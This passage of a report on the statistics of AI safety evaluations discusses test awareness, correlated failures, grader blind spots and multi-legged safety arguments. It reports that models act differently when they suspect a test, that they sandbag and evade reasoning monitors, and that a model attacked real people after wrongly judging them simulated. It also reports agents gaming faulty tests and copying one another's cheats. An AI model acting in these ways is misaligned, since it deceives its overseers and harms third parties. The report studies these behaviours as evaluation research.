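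Anthropic applied these tools to simulated conversations designed to draw out misbehaviour, excluding those that openly mentioned testing. The model showed awareness of being tested in 7.6% of its turns, mostly without stating it, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. As a control, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from internal use of its coding agent and found latent awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%. Signs of awareness were nearly 30 times as common in the tests. Anthropic warns that serious real conversations might lead the model to wrongly suspect a test more often than coding does.

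The measured rate of test awareness depends heavily on whether it is counted per turn or per conversation. If each turn had an independent 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 79% of 20-turn conversations would contain at least one such turn.

In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

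The 96% figure is for considering the possibility of a test, which is weaker than believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 has a figure closer to acting on it. Investigators with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of the model's behavioural audit, and a judge scored how far awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored above the threshold, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

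cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives neither the size nor the direction of the effect. The objection is fair. If all of those choices would otherwise have been harmful, the true rate of harmful behaviour would be 43 percentage points above the measured one. If suspicion made the model more reckless, the true rate would be below it.

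*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) notes that a third-party evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one leading model because its outputs so often mentioned being tested that the results would be unreliable.

A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it. In the same paper, Heidari and colleagues studied six open models, looking for a direction in each model's internal activity that separates benchmark prompts from real users' messages. At the best layer of every model, a random benchmark prompt looked more test-like than a random real message over 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing the best layer inflates that figure somewhat. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty benchmark expressed no awareness of being tested, and the internal signal was nearly useless for predicting which answers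 would. A developer who counts only explicit remarks could therefore miss most of the recognition. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Recognition distorts a score only if the model acts on it. Suppose that a model answers 1% of prompts harmfully when it suspects nothing, and that suspicion multiplies this rate by r. If it suspects a test on a share s of the prompts, its harm rate in the test is

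1% × [(1 − s) + s × r].

The table sets s at 96%, borrowing UK AISI's figure.

| Effect of suspicion | Harm rate in the test | Chance that 520 prompts come out clean |
|---|---|---|
| Model always behaves safely (r = 0) | 0.04% | 81% |
| Harm rate halves (r = 0.5) | 0.52% | 7% |
| No effect (r = 1) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Harm rate doubles (r = 2) | 1.96% | 0.003% |

In the first row, an extreme case, the 520 prompts provide only as much evidence as about 21 that arouse no suspicion. UK AISI tested alignment rather than refusals of harmful requests, and a model that considers whether it is in a test may not change its behavior. Anthropic's published constitution asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, as in the third row. If a model did so, its score would be just as strong as evidence even if it recognized every test. Knowing r is therefore more important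 than counting suspicious remarks again.

Several experiments put r below 1. Anthropic took an early version of Mythos Preview, suppressed internal patterns associated with tests, monitoring and acting differently when observed, and then repeated its behavioural audit. As a control, it also steered the model with patterns unrelated to alignment. Suppressing the test-related patterns reduced explicit remarks about evaluation and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest change was in cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and the altered model still misbehaved less than an unaltered Claude Opus 4.6.

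This evidence is useful because it comes from a leading model and has a control, but it doesn't give a reliable value of r. The suppressed patterns may also carry some general caution, so the experiment could exaggerate the effect of awareness. It could also understate the effect, because Anthropic had to keep the suppression weak to avoid garbled output, and some awareness probably remained. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a similar result for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which suppressing a pattern for "fake or suspicious content" made the model mention testing less often and misbehave more often.

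A simpler approach is to tell the model that it is in a test. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, added a sentence to each prompt saying that the model's behaviour was being evaluated. The bias fell sharply in almost all the models. An announcement is a stronger cue than a model's own suspicion, so this drop is probably closer to an upper limit on the effect of test recognition. Work by UK AISI and the interpretability company Goodfire, which Bharadwaj summarises, found a similar effect without an announcement. Newer open models mention tests more often, and this inflates their measured safety.

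In other experiments, researchers inserted sentences expressing suspicion of a test partway through the written reasoning of eight open models, and the models' answers to safety and alignment questions hardly changed. Removing such sentences also had small effects. The models may have largely settled on their answers before mentioning a test, or the editing itself may interfere. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models can distinguish their own earlier output from inserted text more often than chance.

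Removing mentions of a test from a model's reasoning may also leave its behaviour in place. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, which are harmless annotations in Python code, more often in settings that look like tests. They then resampled the main model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of a test. The model still used type hints 7.0 percentage points more often in test-like settings, and in a smaller model the remaining gap was 65.3 points. Because the models were deliberately trained to behave this way, the gaps don't measure how often the habit arises naturally. But they do show that a small effect from deleting sentences can't establish that r is close to 1.

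### When suspicion makes behaviour worse

The direction of the effect seems to depend on the kind of test the model infers. According to *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B complied with requests from a safety dataset 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of its limits. An experiment that combines both kinds of test could find an average effect near zero even if the model reacts strongly to each. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* suggests that a model may also comply more readily with a harmful request during a test if nothing real seems to be at stake.

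Test recognition becomes dangerous when the model is wrong about what is real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its targets through software they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

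So the written suspicion may have been partly an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model writes in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. This is sensible because a model that mistakes a real situation for a test will behave the same way there. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

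Test recognition can therefore make a score look too good or too bad, and the size of the error differs between models and types of harm. To correct for it, a developer has to measure r for the specific model and harm. The developer can't assume that a value from Mythos Preview's audit, where suppression changed misuse but barely changed deception, holds for another model or test.

### Deliberate underperformance

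Some safety arguments depend on a low score. If a model fails a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons, the developer may conclude that it could not help an attacker much. But a model that recognised the test could appear safe by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Memorisation instead raises the capability score and makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

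Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no instance of sandbagging. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the monitoring would catch a model that deliberately underperformed. In the same card, Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

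UK AISI's tests give independent reason for concern about monitors that rely on written reasoning. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier managed problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do on instruction, and UK AISI has no figures on how often they do it unprompted. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

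Testers can look for sandbagging without reading the model's reasoning by training a copy of the model on correct answers to part of the test and scoring it on the rest. If the copy improves far more than a few examples could have taught it, the original was probably sandbagging. A model trained to underperform can serve as a positive control for this method. A small improvement is weaker evidence that the original was not sandbagging, because the training may have failed to draw out what the model can do.

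## Failures that occur together

A model that recognises a test may behave differently on every prompt in it, so a single cause can determine hundreds of results. Failures that share a cause are correlated, meaning they occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Correlation doesn't necessarily change the average failure rate, but a given number of correlated results provides less information about that rate. Correlation also makes several safeguards more likely to fail at once.

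### Clustered test items

Suppose that a test's 520 prompts consist of 52 requests in ten wordings each. If the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the test amounts to only 52 trials. If results for two wordings of one request are no more alike than results for two different requests, it amounts to 520. Most real tests fall between these extremes, and statisticians estimate where with two formulas:

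design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

effective sample size = number of items / design effect

Here m is the number of items in a cluster and r is the correlation within clusters, which is the share of the variation in results that lies between clusters. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of a score, and the confidence interval widens by its square root. With m = 10 and r = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts give about as much precision as 274 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

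Kaur warns that using 274 in the formula for a clean result gives only a rough approximation, because the design effect describes variance. A better method is to use a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between families of prompts, and calculate the chance of a clean run directly. The table compares an unsafe rate of 1% with a safe rate of 0.5%.

| How the 520 prompts are treated | Chance that the unsafe model passes them all | Shift towards safe |
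|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 14-fold |
| Families of ten, r = 0.1, beta-binomial | 2.6% | 6-fold |
| Families of ten, r = 0.1, as 274 trials | 6.4% | 4-fold |
| Families of ten that always fail together | 59% | 1.3-fold |

Clustering helps an unsafe model to pass because it concentrates the failures in a few families and leaves the others clean.

Measured design effects vary widely. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared standard errors with and without clustering. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with a correlation of about 0.9 among them, so its roughly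 5,000 questions give about as much information as 130 independent ones.

A small correlation between questions in the same group can matter if the groups are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped a benchmark's questions by subject, with about 859 in each group, and compared models with neighbouring ranks. The median correlation in their score differences within a group was 0.001, but this was enough to nearly double the variance compared with independent questions. For one pair of models, this ratio, called the design effect, was 31.5.

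Safety tests also contain prompts that tend to fail together. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found 38 near-duplicates among its 200 harm queries, which leaves 162. Text comparison probably understates the clustering, since prompts with no words in common can fail for the same reason. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), testers filled prompt templates with different details. In 2.2% of templates, every version drew an unsafe answer, orders of magnitude more than if the versions failed independently. The details still mattered, since the first version of a template drew an unsafe answer from Apertus-70B in 12.3% of cases, and at least one version did so in 29.9%. Testing several versions is therefore useful, but each should count as less than a full independent trial.

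### Clean tests that may be correlated

A test run with no failures can't be used to estimate r, because it can't show whether failures cluster. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) therefore extends conservative Bayesian inference to assessors who only suspect that their tests are correlated. The model has two unknowns: x, the probability that a test fails, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, either every test in the run fails or every test passes. The probability of a run with no failures is then 1 − x regardless of its length, so such a run provides no more evidence than a single passed test.

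As before, the assessor states a prior confidence that the system meets its engineering goal, and now also a probability that the tests are positively correlated. The worst prior assigns all of this doubt to a system that only just violates the safety claim and has λ = 1.

In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, the assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. The table applies their theorem to this case, with and without a 1% doubt about correlation.

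| Tests without a failure | Lowest confidence if tests are independent | Lowest confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| 55,000 | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 78.9% |

Confidence peaks and then falls as clean tests accumulate. A system that only just meets the goal has about a 5% chance of passing 300,000 tests, while a bad system with perfectly correlated tests still passes almost every time. The fall is due to the worst-case method, under which the assessor can't assume that a good system is better than its goal, so it is not a reason to stop testing early. But even if the good system might have no faults, the 1% doubt would keep confidence from rising above 98.7%, however many clean tests there were.

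Even smaller doubts about independence matter when the assessor wants high confidence. Salako and Zhao consider a system with the same goal that has passed 100,000 tests. If the tests are independent, the 99% upper bound on the failure probability is 4.7 in 100,000. A 0.35% doubt that they are independent raises the bound to about one in ten.

A few failures can make it easier to become confident later, because a run with both failures and successes can't be perfectly correlated. Without any failures, the assessor needs other evidence to rule out pessimistic explanations, such as that all the inputs were easy or that the test oracle missed failures. Running the oracle on known failures would check whether it misses them.

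### Redundant components

Safety cases often rely on two safeguards, such as a model trained to refuse harmful requests and a filter that checks its answers, in the hope that the two will rarely fail together. Such redundancy works well against hardware wear because parts tend to wear out at different times. It is less clearly effective against design faults, which are present from the start.

Software engineers hoped to get the same benefit from N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the system follows the majority. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.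 Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Twenty-three of the programs were correct more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But the programs failed together far more often than independence predicts, and on some inputs eight failed at once. If they had failed independently at the observed rates, the chance of that happening even once in a million tests would have been less than one in ten billion. The programmers had not copied from one another. Knight and Leveson suggest that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When asked what had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

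The experiment used students and a single problem, so its failure rates may not apply to industrial software. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and the researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The conclusion that matters here is that separate development does not guarantee independent failure, and one clear counterexample is enough to establish it.

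A model published by Eckhardt and Lee in 1985 explains why. Let d be the difficulty of an input, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two versions developed separately both fail on that input with probability d². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

probability of joint failure = (mean of d)² + variance of d.

Assuming independence gives only the first term, which is correct only if all inputs are equally difficult. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and two components each fail on 10% of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each fails on one input in 1,000 overall, so under independence they would fail together on one input in a million. But they fail together on 1% of the hard inputs, which are themselves 1% of all inputs, so the actual joint failure rate is one in 10,000, or 100 times the predicted rate. Disguised requests could be hard for both a model and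 its filter, just as an unusual car can be hard for a detector in every frame.

A developer could measure each component's failure rate perfectly and still make this error, and it is not easy to check for. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. By the rule of three, showing that two components fail together at most once in a billion inputs takes about three billion inputs without a joint failure, which is as many as it would take to test the complete system to the same standard.

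### Language models that make the same mistakes

Language models have made it cheap to write extra versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with such versions. Whether the versions fail separately depends partly on whether the models that wrote them do.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who chooses the two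 best models on the market may therefore get less diversity than expected, even if different companies made them.

Some of this agreement comes from the questions, since otherwise unrelated models can choose the same tempting wrong answer. This is the Eckhardt–Lee effect again, and shared errors are just as dangerous when they arise this way.

More recent measurements also show models failing together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. The paper also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, and infers that the models collectively know the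 answer. This is weak evidence, because on four-option questions at least one of 15 random guessers would be right about as often.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models shared some wrong answers, though the sample was too small for the overlap to be statistically significant. Each model also tended to repeat its wrong answers when asked again, so asking a model several times may not reveal that it is wrong.

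These studies measure factual errors, not harmful behaviour. They also mostly measure how often models agree when both are wrong, but a safety case also depends on how often both are wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that covers both. It calculates the share of answer pairs in which both are wrong in the same way, out of all pairs in which at least one is wrong.

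### Graders with the same blind spots

Shared errors also distort the grades that one language model gives another. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, scoring other models against its answers. The judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. The overstatement was greatest for models from the judge's own company or family. The judge also understated the accuracy of stronger models.

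A similar overlap hides harmful answers in a safety test. Suppose a model answers 1% of prompts harmfully and a grader misses 10% of the harmful answers. The visible harm rate is 0.9%, and a clean run on 520 prompts still shifts the odds towards safety about 10-fold, compared with 14-fold for a perfect grader. Now suppose most of the harmful answers look innocent to models trained in a similar way, and the grader misses 80% of all harmful answers. The visible rate falls to 0.2%, the unsafe model passes 35% of the time, and a clean run shifts the odds only 1.7-fold.

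The 80% figure is hypothetical, but safety training removes the failures that developers can detect, so the failures that remain may be unusually hard for a similar grader to recognise.

Asking the same grader again helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from each of several models. Within items of the same true quality, repeated ratings correlated at 0.50 to 0.93, so by the design effect formula, ten ratings are equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. A grader from another company may help more, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that two accurate graders will still share many errors. They recommend measuring the error separately for each pair of model and grader, using answers whose correctness is already known. For safety tests, that means having people grade a sample of the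 new model's answers, including many that the grader passed.

### Copies that influence one another

Every deployed copy of a model has the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will often make the others fail too. When copies work together, one copy's actions can also cause another to fail.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent violated its instructions by writing code to make the test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

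Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code. Among those who saw a cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. A controlled experiment, in which Vaid wrote the record, confirmed that the cheat itself made a difference. Adding one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for one OpenAI model and from 9% to 86% for another. (The 44% is much higher than the 7% because these agents had been told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, which encouraged cheating by itself.)

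In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2% of the time. The neighbours' influence explains only part of this gap, because cheating neighbours, apart from the planted one, were not assigned at random, so the controlled experiments are better evidence of cause.

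Cheating spread even when a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. The agents may have taken the record partly as permission to cheat and partly as a demonstration of how to pass the test.

The results are limited because all the tasks involved a faulty test, Vaid planted the initial cheat in most experiments, and no agent in the networks cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But for the models that did copy cheats, a single-agent score of 7% is weak evidence of how a team will behave. Single-agent tests never include a teammate's accepted cheat in the prompt, so the single-agent rate is not an upper limit on the rate in use.

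Cheating can also spread without a planted cheater. If 16 agents each have an independent 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one does. If the check accepts that cheat and the others can see it, most of them may copy it. An evaluator who tests teams must also count 256 agents who read one another's work as one cluster rather than 256 separate trials, so twelve such networks provide far less evidence than 3,072 agents working alone.

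Teams can also become less safe without copying anything. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, made up of one manager and eight programmers, on the same two tasks. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The agents were asked to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose which goal to favour. The other task was to write a news recommender that had to balance getting more views against limiting misinformation.

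| Model | Team's safety score relative to a single agent, sepsis | Same, news recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 points | −12 to −17 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point | −12 to −17 points |

Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A developer therefore can't measure the gap once and subtract it from later single-agent scores.

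On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the safety gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team tested the complete program less often and found harmful results less often. When they found one, they were less likely to try to fix it, because it lay outside their assigned part. Across the models, a single agent's safety score was 24 points higher than a team's, but the difference fell to 4 points once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. That supports the explanation without proving it, and the link was weaker for the recommender. Another Claude model identified the behaviours in the transcripts, so the analysis may have missed some of the same problems the agents missed.

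Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to consider safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. A test of one agent can't measure the problem or the remedy, because both concern how the team divides its work.

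### When diversity still helps

Redundancy can still help when failures occur together. In the example with a hard 1% of inputs, adding the second component cut failures from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. This tenfold improvement is valuable, as long as the safety case isn't based on the thousandfold improvement that independent failures would give.

The improvement is larger if the components find different inputs hard. For two components of different kinds, the variance in the Eckhardt–Lee formula becomes the covariance of their difficulties. If the hard 1% for one component overlaps with the hard 1% for the other only by chance, joint failures fall to one in a million, as independence predicts. If the two sets don't overlap, the components never fail together. This favours pairing a learned detector with something that works on another principle, such as a simple emergency stop triggered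 by radar, rather than with a second detector trained on the same images. The overlap still has to be measured by running both components on the inputs where either one fails.

Diversity also helps more when disagreement triggers a safe response than when the majority wins. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if two programs gave different results. Such a system is unsafe only when both programs make the same error. With two language models, this precaution would catch 40% of the cases where both are wrong at the average agreement rate in Kim and colleagues' study, but only 13% at the rate in the study of Colombian law. It also requires a safe fallback, such as stopping a train or having a chat assistant decline to answer. Switching off a car on a motorway would not be safe.

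An agent that objects early enough can stop a failure from spreading to other agents. Vaid found that when the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one honest agent had warned the team, and 2 did after two had. A model that reliably reports faults, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, might therefore protect a team of models that don't, although all the live teams in these experiments ran on a single model. Timing matters because a warning is less effective once a cheat has been accepted. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the automatic check had already accepted it.

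## Combining the doubts into one estimate

Clustered prompts, memorised items and test recognition can all weaken the same clean result, so a decision-maker needs one estimate that accounts for all of them. Clustering and memorisation are fairly easy to include because each reduces the number of prompts that count as evidence. Other faults affect the whole test. If the grader can't detect the harm, for example, or the model behaves well whenever a prompt looks like a test, the result will be clean however many prompts the developer runs.

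### Tests that would be clean regardless

The validity doubt, u, is the probability that a test would have come out clean whether or not the system is safe. If the test does work, which has probability 1 − u, a system with failure rate p passes n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. The overall chance of a clean result is therefore u + (1 − u)(1 − p)^n. Dividing its value for an unsafe system by its value for a safe one gives

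likelihood ratio = [u + (1 − u)(1 − p₁)^n] / [u + (1 − u)(1 − p₀)^n].

If the test is certain to work, a model that responds unsafely to 1% of prompts has a 0.5% chance of completing all 520 AdvBench prompts without an unsafe response. A safe model, with a rate of 0.5%, has a 7.4% chance, so a pass multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 13.7. If there is a 10% chance that the test cannot detect unsafe behaviour and passes every model, those chances rise to 10.5% and 16.6%, and a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.6. About 95% of the unsafe model's passes would then come from tests that could not have caught it.

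| Validity doubt | Shift towards safe if safe models fail 0.5% of the time | Shift if safe models never fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.7-fold | 186-fold |
| 0.1% | 11.7-fold | 157-fold |
| 1% | 5.4-fold | 65-fold |
| 5% | 2.2-fold | 18-fold |
| 10% | 1.6-fold | 9.5-fold |
| 30% | 1.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

If safe models never fail, the bottom of the fraction is 1, and the shift cannot exceed 1/u, where u is the validity doubt. A 100-fold shift therefore requires a validity doubt below 1%, however long the test is.

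If safe models fail occasionally, a longer clean run can be weaker evidence than a shorter one. With a validity doubt of 10% and a 0.5% failure rate for safe models, the shift peaks at about 2.1-fold after 285 clean prompts. After 1,000 it is only 1.06-fold, because even a safe model would be expected to fail about five times by then, so the most likely explanation for the clean run is that the test doesn't work.

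A single failure would rule out the possibility that the test cannot catch any. At these rates, one failure in 520 shifts the odds 6.8-fold towards safety, so it is much stronger evidence of safety than no failures at all. The test may still miss other kinds of failure, however, since a grader that detects crude insults may not detect subtle help with a weapon.

The formula uses the same u for safe and unsafe models, which may overstate how much a pass supports safety. A developer who can't remove a fault may instead train the model to handle the test's style, and a model that misbehaves in use may have learned to behave well when observed. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30% chance of passing regardless of its failure rate, and a safe one has a 5% chance. At the same failure rates as before, the unsafe model passes 30% of the time and the safe one 12%, so a clean result shifts the odds 2.5-fold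 towards danger. If the safe model's failure rate were 0.1%, it would pass 61% of the time, and a clean result would shift the odds twofold towards safety.

### A full estimate for 520 clean prompts

Suppose a model passes all 520 prompts, and a reader starts out thinking its failure rate is equally likely to be 1%, which is unsafe, or 0.1%, which is safe. The prompts come in families of ten rewordings with a correlation of 0.1, the model has memorised half of the families, and the validity doubt is 10%. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured all of them for one model and one test.

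The table applies the doubts one after another. The middle columns use the effective sample size, which is an approximation, and the last column uses the more accurate beta-binomial model.

| Doubts included | Effective clean prompts | Shift towards safe | Confidence that the model is safe | Shift by beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 520 | 111-fold | 99% | 111-fold |
| Clustering | 274 | 12-fold | 92% | 27-fold |
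| Clustering and memorisation | 137 | 3.5-fold | 78% | 5.2-fold |
| All three | 137 | 2.7-fold | 73% | 3.5-fold |

Taken at face value, the test result leaves a 1% chance that the model is unsafe. Accounting for all three doubts raises that chance to 27%. The approximation used for that figure overstates the effect of clustering by more than a factor of two, but a more accurate statistical model still puts the chance at 22%.

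Applied alone, the validity doubt reduces the 111-fold shift the most, to 6.1-fold, compared with 10.5-fold for memorisation and 12-fold for clustering. Its effect looks smallest in the table only because it is applied last, when little evidence is left to discount.

The final shift also depends on which prompts the model has memorised. If it had memorised five rewordings in every family instead of every rewording in half the families, the remaining prompts would be less clustered, and the shift would be 3.5-fold even by the cruder method.

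Other reasonable inputs give different results. With a validity doubt of 30% and four-fifths of the prompts memorised, the shift is 1.4-fold and confidence is 58%. With a doubt of 1% and one-fifth memorised, the shift is 6.7-fold and confidence is 87%. The prior matters at least as much. With the original inputs, a reader who thought the model 80% likely to be safe would end at 92%, and one who started at 20% would end at 40%. None of these readers could reasonably claim 99% confidence based on this test.

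### Arguments with two legs

Engineers have long responded to doubts about one kind of evidence by adding another. A safety case for nuclear software might combine statistical tests with a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Each line of argument is called a leg, and engineers hope that a flaw in one leg will not invalidate the other.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, show why more evidence for the same leg soon stops helping. Let α be the doubt that would remain about the safety claim if the leg's assumptions were true, and d the probability that they are false. If the claim is pessimistically taken to fail whenever the assumptions do, the total doubt is at most

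α(1 − d) + d.

About 4,600 clean tests reduce α to 1% for the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the assessor is also 99% sure that the tests resemble real use, the total doubt is about 2%. More clean tests would reduce α further, but they can't bring the total below d, which is 1% here. Kläs and colleagues use the same formula for their stop-sign detector, with out-of-scope use in place of false assumptions.

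In a second set of examples, α and d are both 10%, so one statistical leg gives 81% confidence. Adding a second statistical leg raises this to 85.5% if there is a 5% chance that both sets of assumptions are false, and to 89.1% if that chance is 1%. Adding a proof instead gives 98.1%, if its assumptions also have a 10% chance of being false, independently of the tests. Part of that gain comes from the proof being stronger, since it would give 90% confidence by itself. If the two sets of assumptions always failed together, adding the tests to the proof would not raise confidence above 90%.

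Assumptions often fail together. Someone who misunderstands what a system should do may write both a wrong specification and a wrong test oracle. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, include this possibility in a model of an argument with one testing leg and one proof leg. They assume that a faulty oracle never reports a failure, as in the formula for validity doubt, and that any program passes a proof against a wrong specification.

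In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves 12% doubt about the claim, and both together leave 4.5%. That is a substantial gain, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%. In another example, a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle more likely, and adding the proof to the tests reduces the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

Favorable evidence can also reduce confidence. In an extreme case, an assessor who starts out 99.6% confident in the claim sees 17,921 clean tests and ends up 67% confident. Such a long run makes the assessor suspect the oracle, which judges whether each test passed, and the probability that it is faulty rises from 0.6% to 47%. A faulty oracle suggests a wrong specification, and a system built to a wrong specification is more likely to be unsafe. In a different case, about 10,000 clean tests alone give 99.96% confidence, and adding a successful proof lowers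 it to 96.7%.

Littlewood and Wright found these cases through a numerical search, and they take no position on whether real experts hold such beliefs. Some of the inputs look odd, such as near-certainty that the specification is correct. But the mechanism is reasonable, and it is the same one that makes 1,000 clean prompts weaker evidence than 285.

### When the safety argument itself is wrong

Validity doubt concerns one test, but a safety claim also depends on the linking argument, which may contain mistakes of its own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss this problem for calculations of very small risks. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance if its argument is sound. With A for "the argument is sound" and X for the catastrophe,

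P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

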